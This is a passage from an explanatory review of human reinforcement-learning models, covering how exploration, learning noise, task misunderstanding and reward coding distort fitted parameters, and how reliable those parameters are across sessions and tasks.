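| 2 | 8.0 points | 27% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5.1 points | 16% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 8% | 0.49 |

An analyst who fitted early and late choices separately, holding β fixed, would conclude that points had become 2.4 times as valuable to this person, when the person had only become surer which option was better. Random exploration therefore makes rewards look less important than they are. Directed exploration can instead make someone seem to prefer the option they value less.

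In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras separated the two kinds of exploration by using machines labelled "safe", which gave the same reward every time, or "risky", which gave varying rewards. The 116 participants made ten choices for each of 30 pairs of machines. Changing which machine in a mixed pair was risky moved the indifference point (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change the slope of the choice curve. Making both machines risky instead of both safe flattened the slope (p < 0.001) but did not significantly move the indifference point.

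Poorer learning about risky machines could also flatten the slope, so Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared models. The full equation did best, with a BIC of 12,689, compared with 12,874 without the total-uncertainty term and 13,493 with value alone. Fan, Gershman and Phelps found the same mixture in two studies with 985 people in total (*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*).

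A liking for gambles would also move the indifference point towards the risky machine. That shift should last for all ten choices, though, while an information bonus should fade as the person learns what the machine pays.

### People who avoid uncertainty

These results describe groups, but to correct one person's inferred values, an analyst needs that person's own exploration bonus. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people the horizon task and two other bandit tasks, and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The intraclass correlation between sessions, which would be 1 if the differences between people stayed exactly the same, was 0.30 for directed exploration in the horizon task and about 0.51 in the other two. People's bonuses in the horizon task correlated only weakly with their bonuses in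 the other two tasks (0.12 and 0.17), while the correlation between those two tasks was 0.39.

In many cases there was no positive bonus for uncertainty. In a task with four options whose payoffs drifted throughout, the bonus was negative on average. Participants avoided the options they knew least about, although seeking them out would have earned more. When Witte and colleagues reanalysed the long games of the horizon task separately, they found almost no bonus. The difference between short and long games arose mainly because people avoided the less-known machine when they had one choice left and stopped avoiding it when they had six. If someone avoids uncertainty, a model without an uncertainty term underestimates how much that person values the less-known option's payoffs.

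Their horizon task may have discouraged exploring. It had only 80 games per session and hid the earlier payoffs. With the payoffs they used, trying the less-known machine once never changed which machine looked better, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. This explanation doesn't apply to the four-option task. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* proposes that people usually approach uncertainty but avoid it when overall uncertainty is highest, because their mental capacity is limited. The four-option task could well be such a case, since all four options keep changing.

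### How much of the noise is random

Wang and Wilson tested whether the extra noise in long games is random by having their students unknowingly play most games twice, several minutes apart, with the same first four payoffs. If the noise is independent each time, someone who picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time will choose differently in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. If the payoffs on the screen fully determine the choice, even in some way the model leaves out, the two choices will always agree.

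The students fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that the payoffs determined at least 14% of the apparent noise (95% interval 5 to 29%). The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, since it includes the effects of anything else that varied between the two games, such as where the student was looking.

Both parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion in long games. A simple explanation is that people gave less weight to the points when they had more choices ahead. The model cannot distinguish this from more noise, for the same reason that no fit can separate β from ρ. Giving points less weight could also raise the fitted information bonus, because the model measures it in points. In the worked example, a bonus of 8 points adds 0.8 to the log-odds of B. If the person gives each point half as much weight and the 0.8 stays the same, the fitted bonus doubles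 to 16 points, even though information attracts the person no more than before.

Response times can also help explain why a person chooses more noisily. The reward signal may be weaker relative to the noise, or the person may decide on less evidence. Earlier work that Wang and Wilson cite attributes most of the change in long games to the weaker signal. Age seems to work differently, since *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) links older adults' reduced random exploration to how much evidence they require before choosing.

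### Errors in the learning update

Some choices of the lower-valued option may involve no exploration. The delta rule updates values exactly, so all the randomness enters at the choice. A version with learning noise adds a random error, ε, to every update:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + ε

A person who slightly misestimates the options' values may pick the one that seems best to them, while an analyst who has computed the exact values sees them pick a worse option.

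Findling and colleagues (2019) used such models to study people's choices when payoffs kept changing. They concluded that most choices of the lower-valued option came from the limited precision of learning, which the models represent as noise in the updates, and not from exploration. The variability of the updates was related to activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and to brief dilations of the pupil. As in Wang and Wilson's experiment, though, the noise term can also include regular influences that the model leaves out.

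Learning noise and random exploration can be indistinguishable on a single choice. Suppose a person always picks the option with the higher stored value, but learning noise gives the difference between the two stored values an error with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the options are 5 points apart, this person picks the worse one 27% of the time, as often as the Thompson sampler who has seen two payoffs from each. A second choice is more informative because the Thompson sampler draws again, and so picks the worse option twice in a row only 7% of the time. An error in a stored value persists, and if it did not change at all between the two choices, the person would pick the worse option twice in a row 27% of the time.

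Noise in choice makes all rewards seem to matter less in the fitted model. Noise in learning can do the same over a long record, but in a short one it can also look like a preference. Suppose an error lowers the remembered value of A from 50 to 42. The person now picks B, which they value at 45, and may keep picking it for some time, because they learn nothing more about A while choosing B. To the analyst, this run of choices looks like a liking for B or like perseveration.

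Learning noise of a constant size can't explain why people choose more noisily in long-horizon games than in short ones, because both start with the same four dictated plays. But players know how long the game will be, and they may attend less carefully to those payoffs when they will have more chances to learn. Wang and Wilson also suggest that reasoning errors could be larger in long games, where the best choice is harder to work out.

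*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) estimated noise in learning and noise in choice separately. When payoffs were more prone to unexpected change, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. A single source of noise would not produce this pattern, but a trade-off between the two parameters in the fit could, so the result depends on how well the task allows them to be estimated separately.

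### Curiosity as something people value

Even with a good estimate of the information bonus, the analyst has to decide whether to count it as part of what the person wants. If someone tries an unfamiliar restaurant to choose better next time, the bonus reflects the value of better meals later. In line with this, *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links the bonus to how much people discount delayed rewards. But someone might also enjoy finding out what the restaurant is like. The "explore" map inferred for mice in the labyrinth could reflect either motive.

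Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) found evidence that people value information for its own sake. Their 257 participants could ask for advance information about one of two randomly selected prizes that counted towards their total payment. Participants differed greatly in how a prize's uncertainty and likely value affected their requests. A model in which people savour each prize in advance explained these differences, but a desire to know the total payment did not.

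The horizon task can help separate curiosity from investment. Suppose a person's bonus is 8 points with six choices left and 2 points with one left. The 6-point difference is probably investment, because information has no further use after the last choice. The remaining 2 points could come from curiosity or from a taste for uncertain outcomes. To distinguish these, an experimenter could let the person give up a few points after the last choice to see what the other machine would have given. A curious person might accept, but someone who only likes uncertain outcomes would have no reason to.

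An analyst who wants to predict the person's next choice should include the whole exploration bonus, whatever its source. An adviser choosing for the person should consider where the bonus comes from. If it comes only from the value of learning which option gives more points, an adviser who already knows that A gives 5 points more than B should pick A, even though the person in the worked example would pick B 57% of the time, because the person no longer needs to try B to find out. If the bonus comes from curiosity, the person loses something they value when the adviser always picks A.

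## Do people solve the task, and seek the reward, that the experimenter assumes?

Participants in the horizon task know how many choices they have left, so an analyst can reasonably assume that they explore with that number in mind. In most experiments, participants' beliefs and goals are less clear. They may think that a slot machine is due for a win, or care more about getting more than the other option would have given than about collecting points. Every model of learning assumes a task representation (what the participant believes about how the task works) and a definition of what the participant counts as a reward. If either assumption is wrong, fitting the model still produces parameter estimates, but the error distorts them.

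### Planning and habit in two steps

Much of the evidence about task representations comes from the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The rats that Venditto and colleagues modelled did a version of it. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes the human version, in which a person first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its usual second-stage state on 70% of trials and to the other option's usual state on 30%. In the second stage, the person chooses between two more options, whose chances of reward drift slowly.

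Psychologists call learners model-free if they repeat first choices that came before a reward, and model-based if they use a mental map of which choice leads where. (This "model" is the participant's map of the task, not the analyst's model of the learner.) As with the rats, the two behave differently after a rare transition leads to a reward. A model-free learner repeats the first choice, while a model-based learner tends to switch.

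The table shows how likely three artificial learners are to repeat their first choice in a simplified task with only one option in each second-stage state. All values start at 0.5, and β is 5. The habitual learner updates the value of its first choice directly, with α = 0.2. The planner updates the value of the state it reached, with α = 0.5, and uses the 70% and 30% transition probabilities to calculate the value of each first choice. The muddled planner does the same, but with α = 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones.

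| Last trial | Habitual learner | Planner | Muddled planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 62% | 62% | 69% |
| Common transition, no reward | 38% | 38% | 31% |
| Rare transition, reward | 62% | 38% | 45% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 38% | 62% | 55% |

Analysts usually treat an overall effect of reward as a sign of habit, and an effect of reward that reverses after rare transitions as a sign of planning. They also fit a hybrid model with a weight between 0 (pure habit) and 1 (pure planning). People in the early experiments showed both effects, so researchers concluded that people mix the two strategies.

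This matters for inferring values because the same choice implies opposite preferences under the two strategies. Suppose a habitual learner picks A, reaches, by a rare transition, the state that B usually leads to, wins a coin there and picks A again. An analyst who assumes that everybody plans will conclude that the person prefers the state that A usually leads to, even though the coin came from the other state.

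### Planners with a wrong map

The muddled planner in the table never acts from habit. But if we average over common and rare transitions, it repeats its first choice 57% of the time after a reward and 43% of the time after no reward, so the usual analysis would classify it as partly habitual.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated planners with this pair of learning rates, and others that wrongly believed that choosing one of the first-stage symbols halved the value of whatever came next. The standard analyses misclassified both as mixtures of planning and habit. The false belief would also look like a preference between the symbols themselves. If both second-stage states are worth 0.6, this planner values the supposedly unlucky symbol at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, so with β = 5 it avoids the unlucky one 82% of the time.

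Feher da Silva and Hare also changed the instructions. They gave 45 people a story about either a magic carpet or a spaceship to explain why rare transitions happened. The probabilities were the same as in the original task. The median weight on planning was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 for the 17 people in the original experiment and 0.27 for 206 people in a later one. These were separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

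In the spaceship version, some first-stage displays looked different but meant the same thing. A reward affected the next choice about equally whether or not the display had changed. This is harder to explain by habit, because a habit should attach to a particular display. Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that the remaining effect of reward in that version came from a wrong map of the task.

An article with almost the same title, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, describes how this work began. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had found negative effects of reward that neither planning nor habit could explain, and concluded that people had misunderstood the task. They expected a story to reduce the confusion, but not to eliminate the evidence for habit. Their full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, appeared in 2020.

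However, a later replication with 59 people who heard the carpet story again found a mixture of planning and habit, and excluding those who failed a comprehension question did not meaningfully change the result. Planning can also resemble habit in people who understand the task. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers people who plan both steps in advance, for example "left, then right", and carry out the second step whatever state they reach. If the sequence earns a reward after a rare transition, they have good reason to repeat it, which means repeating the first choice as a habitual learner would.

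### People who get no instructions

If wrong maps explain everything that looks like habit, people should show some sign of using a map even when nobody has described the task to them. *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simpler task. Participants chose an upper or lower circle, which lit a circle on the left or right with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pressing the key for the lit circle sometimes produced a coin. The side more likely to produce a coin changed from time to time. Nobody explained any of this to the participants, who completed three sessions of 300 trials in one day.

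In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers tended to repeat rewarded choices, and the type of transition made no detectable difference. By the third session, the choices of only 10 showed statistically significant evidence of planning. About three of the 67 would pass this test by chance, so the true number may be lower, although the test could also miss people who plan only a little. Only 3 of 20 people showed planning in a version that forced them to slow down, so choosing too quickly does not explain the result.

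The researchers then explained the task to some participants before a fourth session. Among participants who had not been planning, 21 of the 41 who received the explanation began to plan, compared with 1 of the 16 who received none.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues argue that the early behaviour was habit rather than planning based on false beliefs about the task. They tested three models of planners with such beliefs, and all fitted worse than the standard models. Reward also affected choices from the first trials, before anyone could have formed an elaborate theory of the task. This is good evidence that habit-like learning occurs in people facing an unfamiliar task. But as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept, it is weak evidence about the original task, where people do receive instructions. The three models also cover only a few of the false beliefs that people might hold.

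In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people learned that the coloured shape they picked would affect what came next, but not that only the colour mattered. Reward strongly affected their next choice, and the group as a whole showed no sign of planning. Nine of the 21 had a positive planning score, about as many as we would expect if nobody planned and the scores varied randomly around zero.

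Explaining the task also increased participants' fitted perseveration, a parameter that seems to have little to do with planning. It rose by 1.63, significantly more than in the group that heard no explanation. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people repeated their choices more because they now knew that the better side changed only occasionally. A high perseveration parameter can therefore reflect a sensible belief about how stable the task is, as well as habit or inertia.

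Comparisons between patients and healthy people may depend on instructions too. Without instructions, planning increased less over the three sessions in 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) than in the healthy volunteers. After the explanation, 15 of the 41 people with OCD who had not been planning began to, and the OCD group's increase in planning did not differ significantly from the healthy group's. This suggests that people with OCD had more trouble working out the task's structure than using it. But earlier studies found a planning deficit in OCD even in the original task, which has long instructions, perhaps because that task demands more working memory.

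### Believing that one option is good at a time

Beliefs about structure also distort the learning rate. Suppose a person in a reversal task believes, correctly, that one of two options, A and B, pays on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and that they swap with a probability of 5% after each play. If p is the probability the person assigns to A being the better option, A's expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.6p and B's is 0.8 − 0.6p.

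At first p is 0.5. The person picks A and wins. Bayes' rule raises p to 0.8, and the possibility of a swap then lowers it to 0.77. The expected payoff rises to 0.66 for A and falls to 0.34 for B, although the person has learned nothing directly about B. A delta rule that starts both values at 0.5 would need α = 0.65 to produce the same difference between A and B if it updated only the chosen option, or α = 0.32 if it updated both options in opposite directions.

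After a long run of wins on A, the person's belief that A is good levels off at about 0.93. One failure lowers it to 0.75 and a second lowers it to 0.44, so the person stays after one failure and prefers B after two. A delta rule that ends the same run with values of 1 for A and 0.2 for B will change its preference after exactly two failures only if its learning rate α is between 0.55 and 0.80. The person is using all the past outcomes, together with a correct belief about how the task works, but an analyst would take such a high learning rate to mean that the person remembers little beyond the last few.

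Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, found that a model of this kind described people better than delta-rule models did. Their 427 online participants saw nine pictures arranged in three columns and chose a column on each trial. One picture was the target, and a column paid 80% of the time if it contained the target and 20% if it didn't. The target changed every 20 to 30 trials. Participants knew the payoff probabilities and knew that the target would change, but not when. The best model was a hidden Markov model in which the participant infers the hidden state, here the identity of the target. (In the mouse studies, the analyst uses such a model to infer the animal's state.)

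One of its parameters is how often the person expects the target to change. In the two-option example, someone who expects a swap on 20% of trials instead of 5% will abandon A after a single failure, even after a long run of wins. In the experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, people who had found the target switched away from it after an unlucky failure 34% of the time on average, and more anxious people switched more often (p < 0.001). The fitted expectation of change statistically accounted for the link between anxiety and switching. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers collected it in April 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic. If the expectation of change did cause the extra switching, anxious people earned fewer rewards because they expected the task to be less stable, and their lower earnings are not evidence that they cared less about the rewards.

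### Outcomes compared with the alternatives

A person who understands the task perfectly may still not value its outcomes as the analyst does. Most learner models use the number on the screen as the outcome's value, but people also seem to judge an outcome against what else they could have received. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed several experiments that show this, the largest of which, by Bavard and colleagues (2021), had 800 participants.

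Each participant learned about four pairs of symbols, in which one symbol won on 75% of plays and the other on 25%. A win was worth 10 points in two of the pairs and 1 point in the other two. People picked the better symbol 71% of the time in the 10-point pairs and 67% of the time in the 1-point pairs. If they had coded outcomes in points, with the same β throughout, they would have picked it only about 52% of the time in the 1-point pairs, because the difference in value between the symbols was ten times smaller.

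These results could come from people rescaling the rewards or from a β ten times higher in the 1-point pairs. The test phase separates the two explanations because people chose between symbols from different pairs. A symbol that gave 10 points on 25% of plays is worth 2.5 points on average, and one that gave 1 point on 75% of plays is worth 0.75. If people learned values in points, any positive β would lead them to choose the first symbol more than half the time. They chose it only 42% of the time, significantly less than half.

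Taken at face value, these choices imply that winning 10 points was worth less than three times as much to participants as winning 1 point. Yet they would presumably have taken 10 points over 3 if offered that choice directly.

People make similar errors with losses. Gold and colleagues tested 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. In some pairs of symbols, the only outcomes were losing or breaking even. In others, they were winning or breaking even. When participants chose between the better symbol from a losing pair and the worse symbol from a winning pair, they picked the one from the winning pair only 40% of the time, although it occasionally won and the other never did. In an experiment with 60 people, Bavard and colleagues (2018) found that participants chose a symbol worth 0.075 on average in 71% of the test trials that included it, but chose one worth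 0.25 in only 41% of its trials.

Bavard and colleagues explain such results by range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome r between the worst and best outcomes available in its context:

relative reward = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

A win then counts as 1 in every pair, whether it brought 1 point or 10. The symbol that wins 75% of the time has a value of 0.75 and the one that wins 25% of the time has a value of 0.25, even though the second is worth more points on average.

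### Reaching a goal as a reward

Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, which in these tasks is to get the best outcome on offer. The reward they learn from is

ω × (goal reached) + (1 − ω) × r

where "goal reached" is 1 or 0, and ω is the weight on reaching the goal. Suppose that 10 points count as 1 and 1 point counts as 0.1, that any win counts as reaching the goal, and that ω is 0.5. The symbol that often pays 1 point then has an average value of 0.41, and the one that occasionally pays 10 points has an average value of 0.25. The person prefers the poorer symbol whenever ω is above about 0.26.

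In most of the earlier experiments, both accounts predict the same preferences, and model comparison did not consistently favor either one. The goal account did better on the data from 800 people and slightly better on the data from Gold and colleagues, while range adaptation did slightly better on the 2018 data. Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the two accounts predict different preferences.

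Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low, a middle and a high symbol, worth 14, 50 and 86 points on average, and people saw the outcomes of all the symbols on offer. Some trials offered all three symbols in a set, and others offered only two. In the two-symbol trials, the first set's middle symbol appeared 20 times with the low one, so choosing it reached the goal, while the second set's middle symbol appeared 20 times with the high one, so choosing it missed the goal. Range adaptation predicts no preference between the two middle symbols, because each lies halfway between the worst and best of its set. When people later chose between them, they picked the first set's symbol 76% of the time. A second sample of 55 people showed the same pattern.

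Range adaptation could still explain this preference if people treated each pair as its own context, since the first middle symbol is the best of its pair and the second is the worst. To discourage people from treating the pairs separately, the researchers ran a control experiment with another 50 participants in which the third symbol and its outcome stayed visible but couldn't be chosen. These participants showed the preference too.

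Repetition is another possible explanation. People had good reason to choose the first set's middle symbol on about 20 trials and the second set's on hardly any, so a choice kernel would also favour the first. In the experiment with 800 people, it would likewise favour the symbol that often paid 1 point, because people had learned to choose it. However, participants in the three-symbol experiment also estimated each symbol's value on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the first middle symbol 56 on average and the second 39, though both had paid 50. A habit of choosing a symbol would not by itself change people's estimates of what it had paid, so the estimates are better evidence of different learned values than the choices are.

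Other experiments suggest that outcomes can be rewarding without money or points. According to Molinaro and Collins, McDougle and colleagues showed in 2022 that even an abstract goal people had encountered only once could take on value and contribute to the brain's value-learning signals. *Sensitivity to intrinsic rewards is domain general and related to mental health* reports three experiments, with 132, 171 and 180 people, in which participants liked and wanted intrinsic rewards, which are outcomes that are satisfying in themselves. Participants also learned to choose the cues that led to these rewards, as they did for money but not for neutral outcomes.

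If a participant adopts a private goal, such as finding out which symbol is best or never losing twice in a row, a model that codes coins as 1 and everything else as 0 leaves out part of what the person is working for. But an analyst who is free to add any goal can find one that fits almost any choice. Molinaro and Collins avoided this problem by fixing the goal and registering their predictions before collecting the data.

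### Asking participants directly

Researchers can check some of these assumptions by asking participants, and many now require them to pass a quiz before they start. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, for example, participants heard the magic-carpet story, answered seven multiple-choice questions and then did 25 practice trials. A quiz can identify people who have misunderstood the rules, but those who pass won't necessarily follow the rules when they make choices.

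Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, give the clearest demonstration. On each trial, 504 people chose between two colours drawn from a set of four. Only the colour affected the chance of winning a coin, and the side of the screen it appeared on was random. The instructions said so, half the participants also heard a story that made sense of it, and everyone had to answer every question in a quiz correctly. When neither colour had appeared on the previous trial, the last outcome provided no useful information, but people were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just brought a coin.

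The effect is small. With β = 5, a shift of that size corresponds to valuing the side at about 3% of a coin. But it persisted when 158 people practised for three days, and it also appeared for colour in a version where only the side mattered. The model included separate terms for repeating a side and repeating a colour, so perseveration is an unlikely explanation. People who showed the effect more strongly chose less accurately and earned less. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 50 people who had done the two-step task with one of Feher da Silva and Hare's stories. So some habit-like learning occurs even when people have understood the task. Their choices can therefore reveal a value that they would sincerely and correctly say they have no reason to hold.

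People can also know how a task works without using that knowledge. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants had to move the cursor down the screen before the second-stage picture appeared. To save time, they could move towards the side where they expected it, so the cursor showed what they had learned about the transitions even if their choices did not. Reaction times provided similar evidence in the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues. In the first session, before their choices showed any planning, people responded in 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, because they had already prepared to respond to the usual circle.

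Whether people use what they know may depend on what they stand to gain. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide how much people rely on planning. A person who plans less may know the task's transitions less well, or may have decided that planning isn't worth the effort. Experimenters can't distinguish these explanations from a fitted weight on planning, but asking participants about the transitions once the session ends could help.

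Verbal reports also help infer what people find rewarding. If people choose the first middle symbol because they wrongly remember it as paying more, telling them that both symbols paid 50 should remove the preference. If they still prefer it, they may like it for some other reason or choose it from habit. Molinaro and Collins's participants reported different values for the two symbols, so a false belief probably explains at least part of their preference. An adviser trying to maximize their points should ignore that part.

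## Do fitted parameters stay the same across weeks and tasks?

Explaining the two-step task to people raised their fitted perseveration within a day. A second session of any task can also give different parameters for the same person, who now knows more about the task and may be in a different mood. This matters when researchers use a parameter to describe someone, for example to predict which patients will respond to a drug. They can't learn much about a person from a learning rate that is high one month and low the next.

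### How reliability is computed

To measure test-retest reliability, researchers test the same people twice and fit the model to each session. The intraclass correlation is then

ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

where V(between) is the variance due to lasting differences between people, and V(within) is the variance of one person's estimates from session to session. An ICC of 1 means that everyone gets the same estimate both times. An ICC of 0 means that the first session gives no information about who will score high in the second.

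Some versions of the ICC ignore a shift that is the same for everyone, and others count it as disagreement. Suppose three people have learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the first session, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the second. Every rate rose by 0.2, so the first kind of ICC is 1 and the second is 0.33.

Low reliability weakens the correlation between a parameter and anything else. The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

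observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If a learning rate has a reliability of 0.5, a depression questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and their true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs about 76 people instead of 29.

A task can have low reliability and still produce a clear effect in a group. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, which is harder when the word names a different colour. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that even a small sample can show this effect, although its test-retest reliability is often low. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) called this pattern *The reliability paradox*.

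For example, suppose people's learning rates are higher for wins than for losses by 0.30 on average, and each session measures a person's win-loss difference with an error whose standard deviation is 0.10. If the true differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05 across people, the ICC is 0.20, but the average effect is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the measurements, so nearly everyone shows it. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC rises to 0.80 and the average effect falls to 1.3 times the standard deviation of the measurements. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* adds that some tasks may have become popular because people differ little on them, which makes their effects easy to replicate.

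Researchers disagree about whether poor reliability also harms comparisons between groups. Schaaf and colleagues say that a difference between patients and controls can still be detected if it is large enough. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability makes group differences look smaller too. Both points are correct. With a reliability of 0.25, a true difference of half a standard deviation will appear as a quarter of one, and detecting it will take about four times as many participants as with perfect reliability.

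### The same task, weeks later

Schaaf and colleagues tested two groups of online volunteers twice, five weeks apart. One group did the bandit task with everyday objects described at the start. The other did a reversal task, making 250 choices between a circle and a square while the better shape changed several times. After dropouts and exclusions, 69 people remained in the bandit group and 47 in the reversal group. Of the six models, those with separate learning rates for gains and losses fitted best. The table gives the ICCs for the simplest of these, followed by the ICCs for simulated people whose parameters were identical in both sessions.

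| Task and fitting method | β | α for gains | α for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, maximum likelihood | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Bandit, maximum a posteriori | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Bandit, hierarchical | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Bandit, hierarchical, simulated people | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Reversal, maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Reversal, maximum a posteriori | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
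| Reversal, hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Reversal, hierarchical, simulated people | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Other measures of the same volunteers were more reliable than the learning rates. Personality scores had ICCs of 0.67 to 0.93, and a ten-item reasoning test had an ICC of 0.60. In the bandit task, simple counts of behaviour had ICCs of 0.53 for staying after a win and 0.48 for switching after a loss. These samples are small, though, and with 69 people an estimated ICC of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.43.

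Mkrtchian and colleagues found better reliability when they retested 50 people after two weeks on their task with four drifting options. The ICCs were 0.60 for learning from rewards, 0.63 for learning from punishments, 0.52 for reward sensitivity and 0.45 for punishment sensitivity. The ICC was only 0.01 for the lapse parameter, which is the probability of choosing at random. Their simulations had already shown that the fit recovered this parameter poorly.

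They also predicted each person's second-session choices from their first-session parameters. The model gave the actual choices an average probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. Other people's parameters did worse (p = 0.003), but the group's average parameters did about as well as the person's own (p = 0.30), even though the ICCs were near 0.6.

The same people also chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts, with no feedback to learn from. The ICCs were 0.68 for loss aversion, 0.78 for risk aversion and 0.80 for inverse temperature. A person's own parameters predicted their later choices better than the group's average parameters did.

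Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023) collected many more sessions per person for *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*. In their smartphone game, players fight a virus by choosing between two medicines whose chances of working drift over time. The 384 players completed 9,729 runs of 150 choices, at least two hours apart. The ICC was 0.23 for the learning rate for wins, 0.53 for the learning rate for losses, and about 0.33 for reward sensitivity.

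Players also rated how they felt before each run, and these ratings had ICCs of 0.30 for alertness, 0.40 for happiness and 0.46 for stress. Relative to the differences between players, a player's learning parameters therefore changed from run to run about as much as their mood did. The ICC of the learning rate for wins may be low partly because that rate hardly affected how many points a player earned in this game.

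### Noise, practice and change in the person

An estimate can change between sessions because the fit is noisy, because practice has changed how the person does the task, or because the person has changed for some other reason. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to know how much each contributes.

Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted the sessions separately and also in one joint model, which estimates how people's underlying parameters correlate across sessions after allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate. For learning from punishments, this correlation was 0.85, while the separate estimates had an ICC of 0.63. If both figures are right, roughly 63% of the variance in one session's estimates comes from lasting differences between people, 11% from change over the two weeks, and 26% from estimation noise.

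The same arithmetic gives a very different result for Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task. The loss learning rate had an ICC of 0.22 in real people and 0.86 in simulated ones, which would mean 22% lasting differences, 64% change and 14% noise. Schaaf and colleagues also conclude that their participants' learning had changed. But they drew the simulated people's parameters from distributions fitted to the real data. If part of the spread in those distributions was noise, real people differ less than the simulated ones did, and the true limit on reliability is lower than 0.86. The simulations also assume that people learn exactly as the model does. A person who stops learning halfway through a block and settles on one picture breaks that assumption, and might do so in only one of the two sessions.

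Practice effects are easier to demonstrate. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*. On each trial a robot entered a scanner, and the participant either pressed a key to repair it or did nothing. Participants could win points with some robots and lose points with others, and they had to learn whether pressing was correct for each robot. People tend to press when they could win and hold back when they could lose, whether or not that is correct. Psychiatrists are interested in how strong these two biases are.

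In the first experiment, 103 people were invited to do the task four times in four weeks. They were correct on 85% of trials in the first session and on nearly all trials in later sessions. Fitted sensitivity to rewards and to punishments almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, and then levelled off. The model has no separate inverse temperature, so more consistent choice appears as greater sensitivity. The increase probably reflects this rather than points becoming three times as desirable in three days.

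People's rankings on these sensitivities nevertheless stayed almost the same, with average correlations between sessions of 0.90 for rewards and 0.97 for punishments. A parameter can therefore be highly reliable even if its values change. Rankings were less stable for other parameters, with correlations of 0.40 for the reward learning rate, 0.40 for the bias towards pressing and 0.47 for the bias towards holding back.

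Zorowitz and colleagues suspected that people had discovered a shortcut. Each block contained one robot of each type, so someone who knew that one of the two point-winning robots needed a press could deduce that the other did not. In a second experiment, with 110 new participants, they mixed the types unpredictably and used 24 robots shown 8 to 12 times each, instead of 8 robots shown 30 times each. The three correlations rose to 0.85, 0.71 and 0.69. The fitting method was the same in both experiments, so it can't explain the improvement, but they also changed the colours and the timing. Some practice effects remained, and participants found the new version more mentally demanding, which could be a problem with patients.

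Practice also changed the parameters in the smartphone game. As players completed more runs, their learning rate for losses fell, their reward sensitivity rose and they earned more points. The estimates from a single run agreed more closely with the player's average over the other runs with each run until about the seventh. Most experiments record only a first session, which in this game was the least typical of the player.

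In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the change that remains after practice. Every week for 12 weeks, 90 people did seven short tasks and reported their mood and daily activities. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) of the fitted parameters ranged from about 0.45 for lapses in a go/no-go task to 0.99 for sensitivity to outcomes in the same task. In the bandit task with "safe" and "risky" machines, they were 0.49 for the weight on value and about 0.6 for the two weights on uncertainty.

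A second model divided each parameter's variation over the weeks into practice, mood and a remainder. Practice contributed 29 to 48% of the variation in the three bandit weights, with each source measured by its standard deviation. Mood contributed much less. People in a better mood gave less weight to the difference in uncertainty between the machines, but mood accounted for only about 6% of the variation in that weight. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, stress was associated with faster learning from losses and happiness with slower learning, but neither had a detectable effect in their reversal task.

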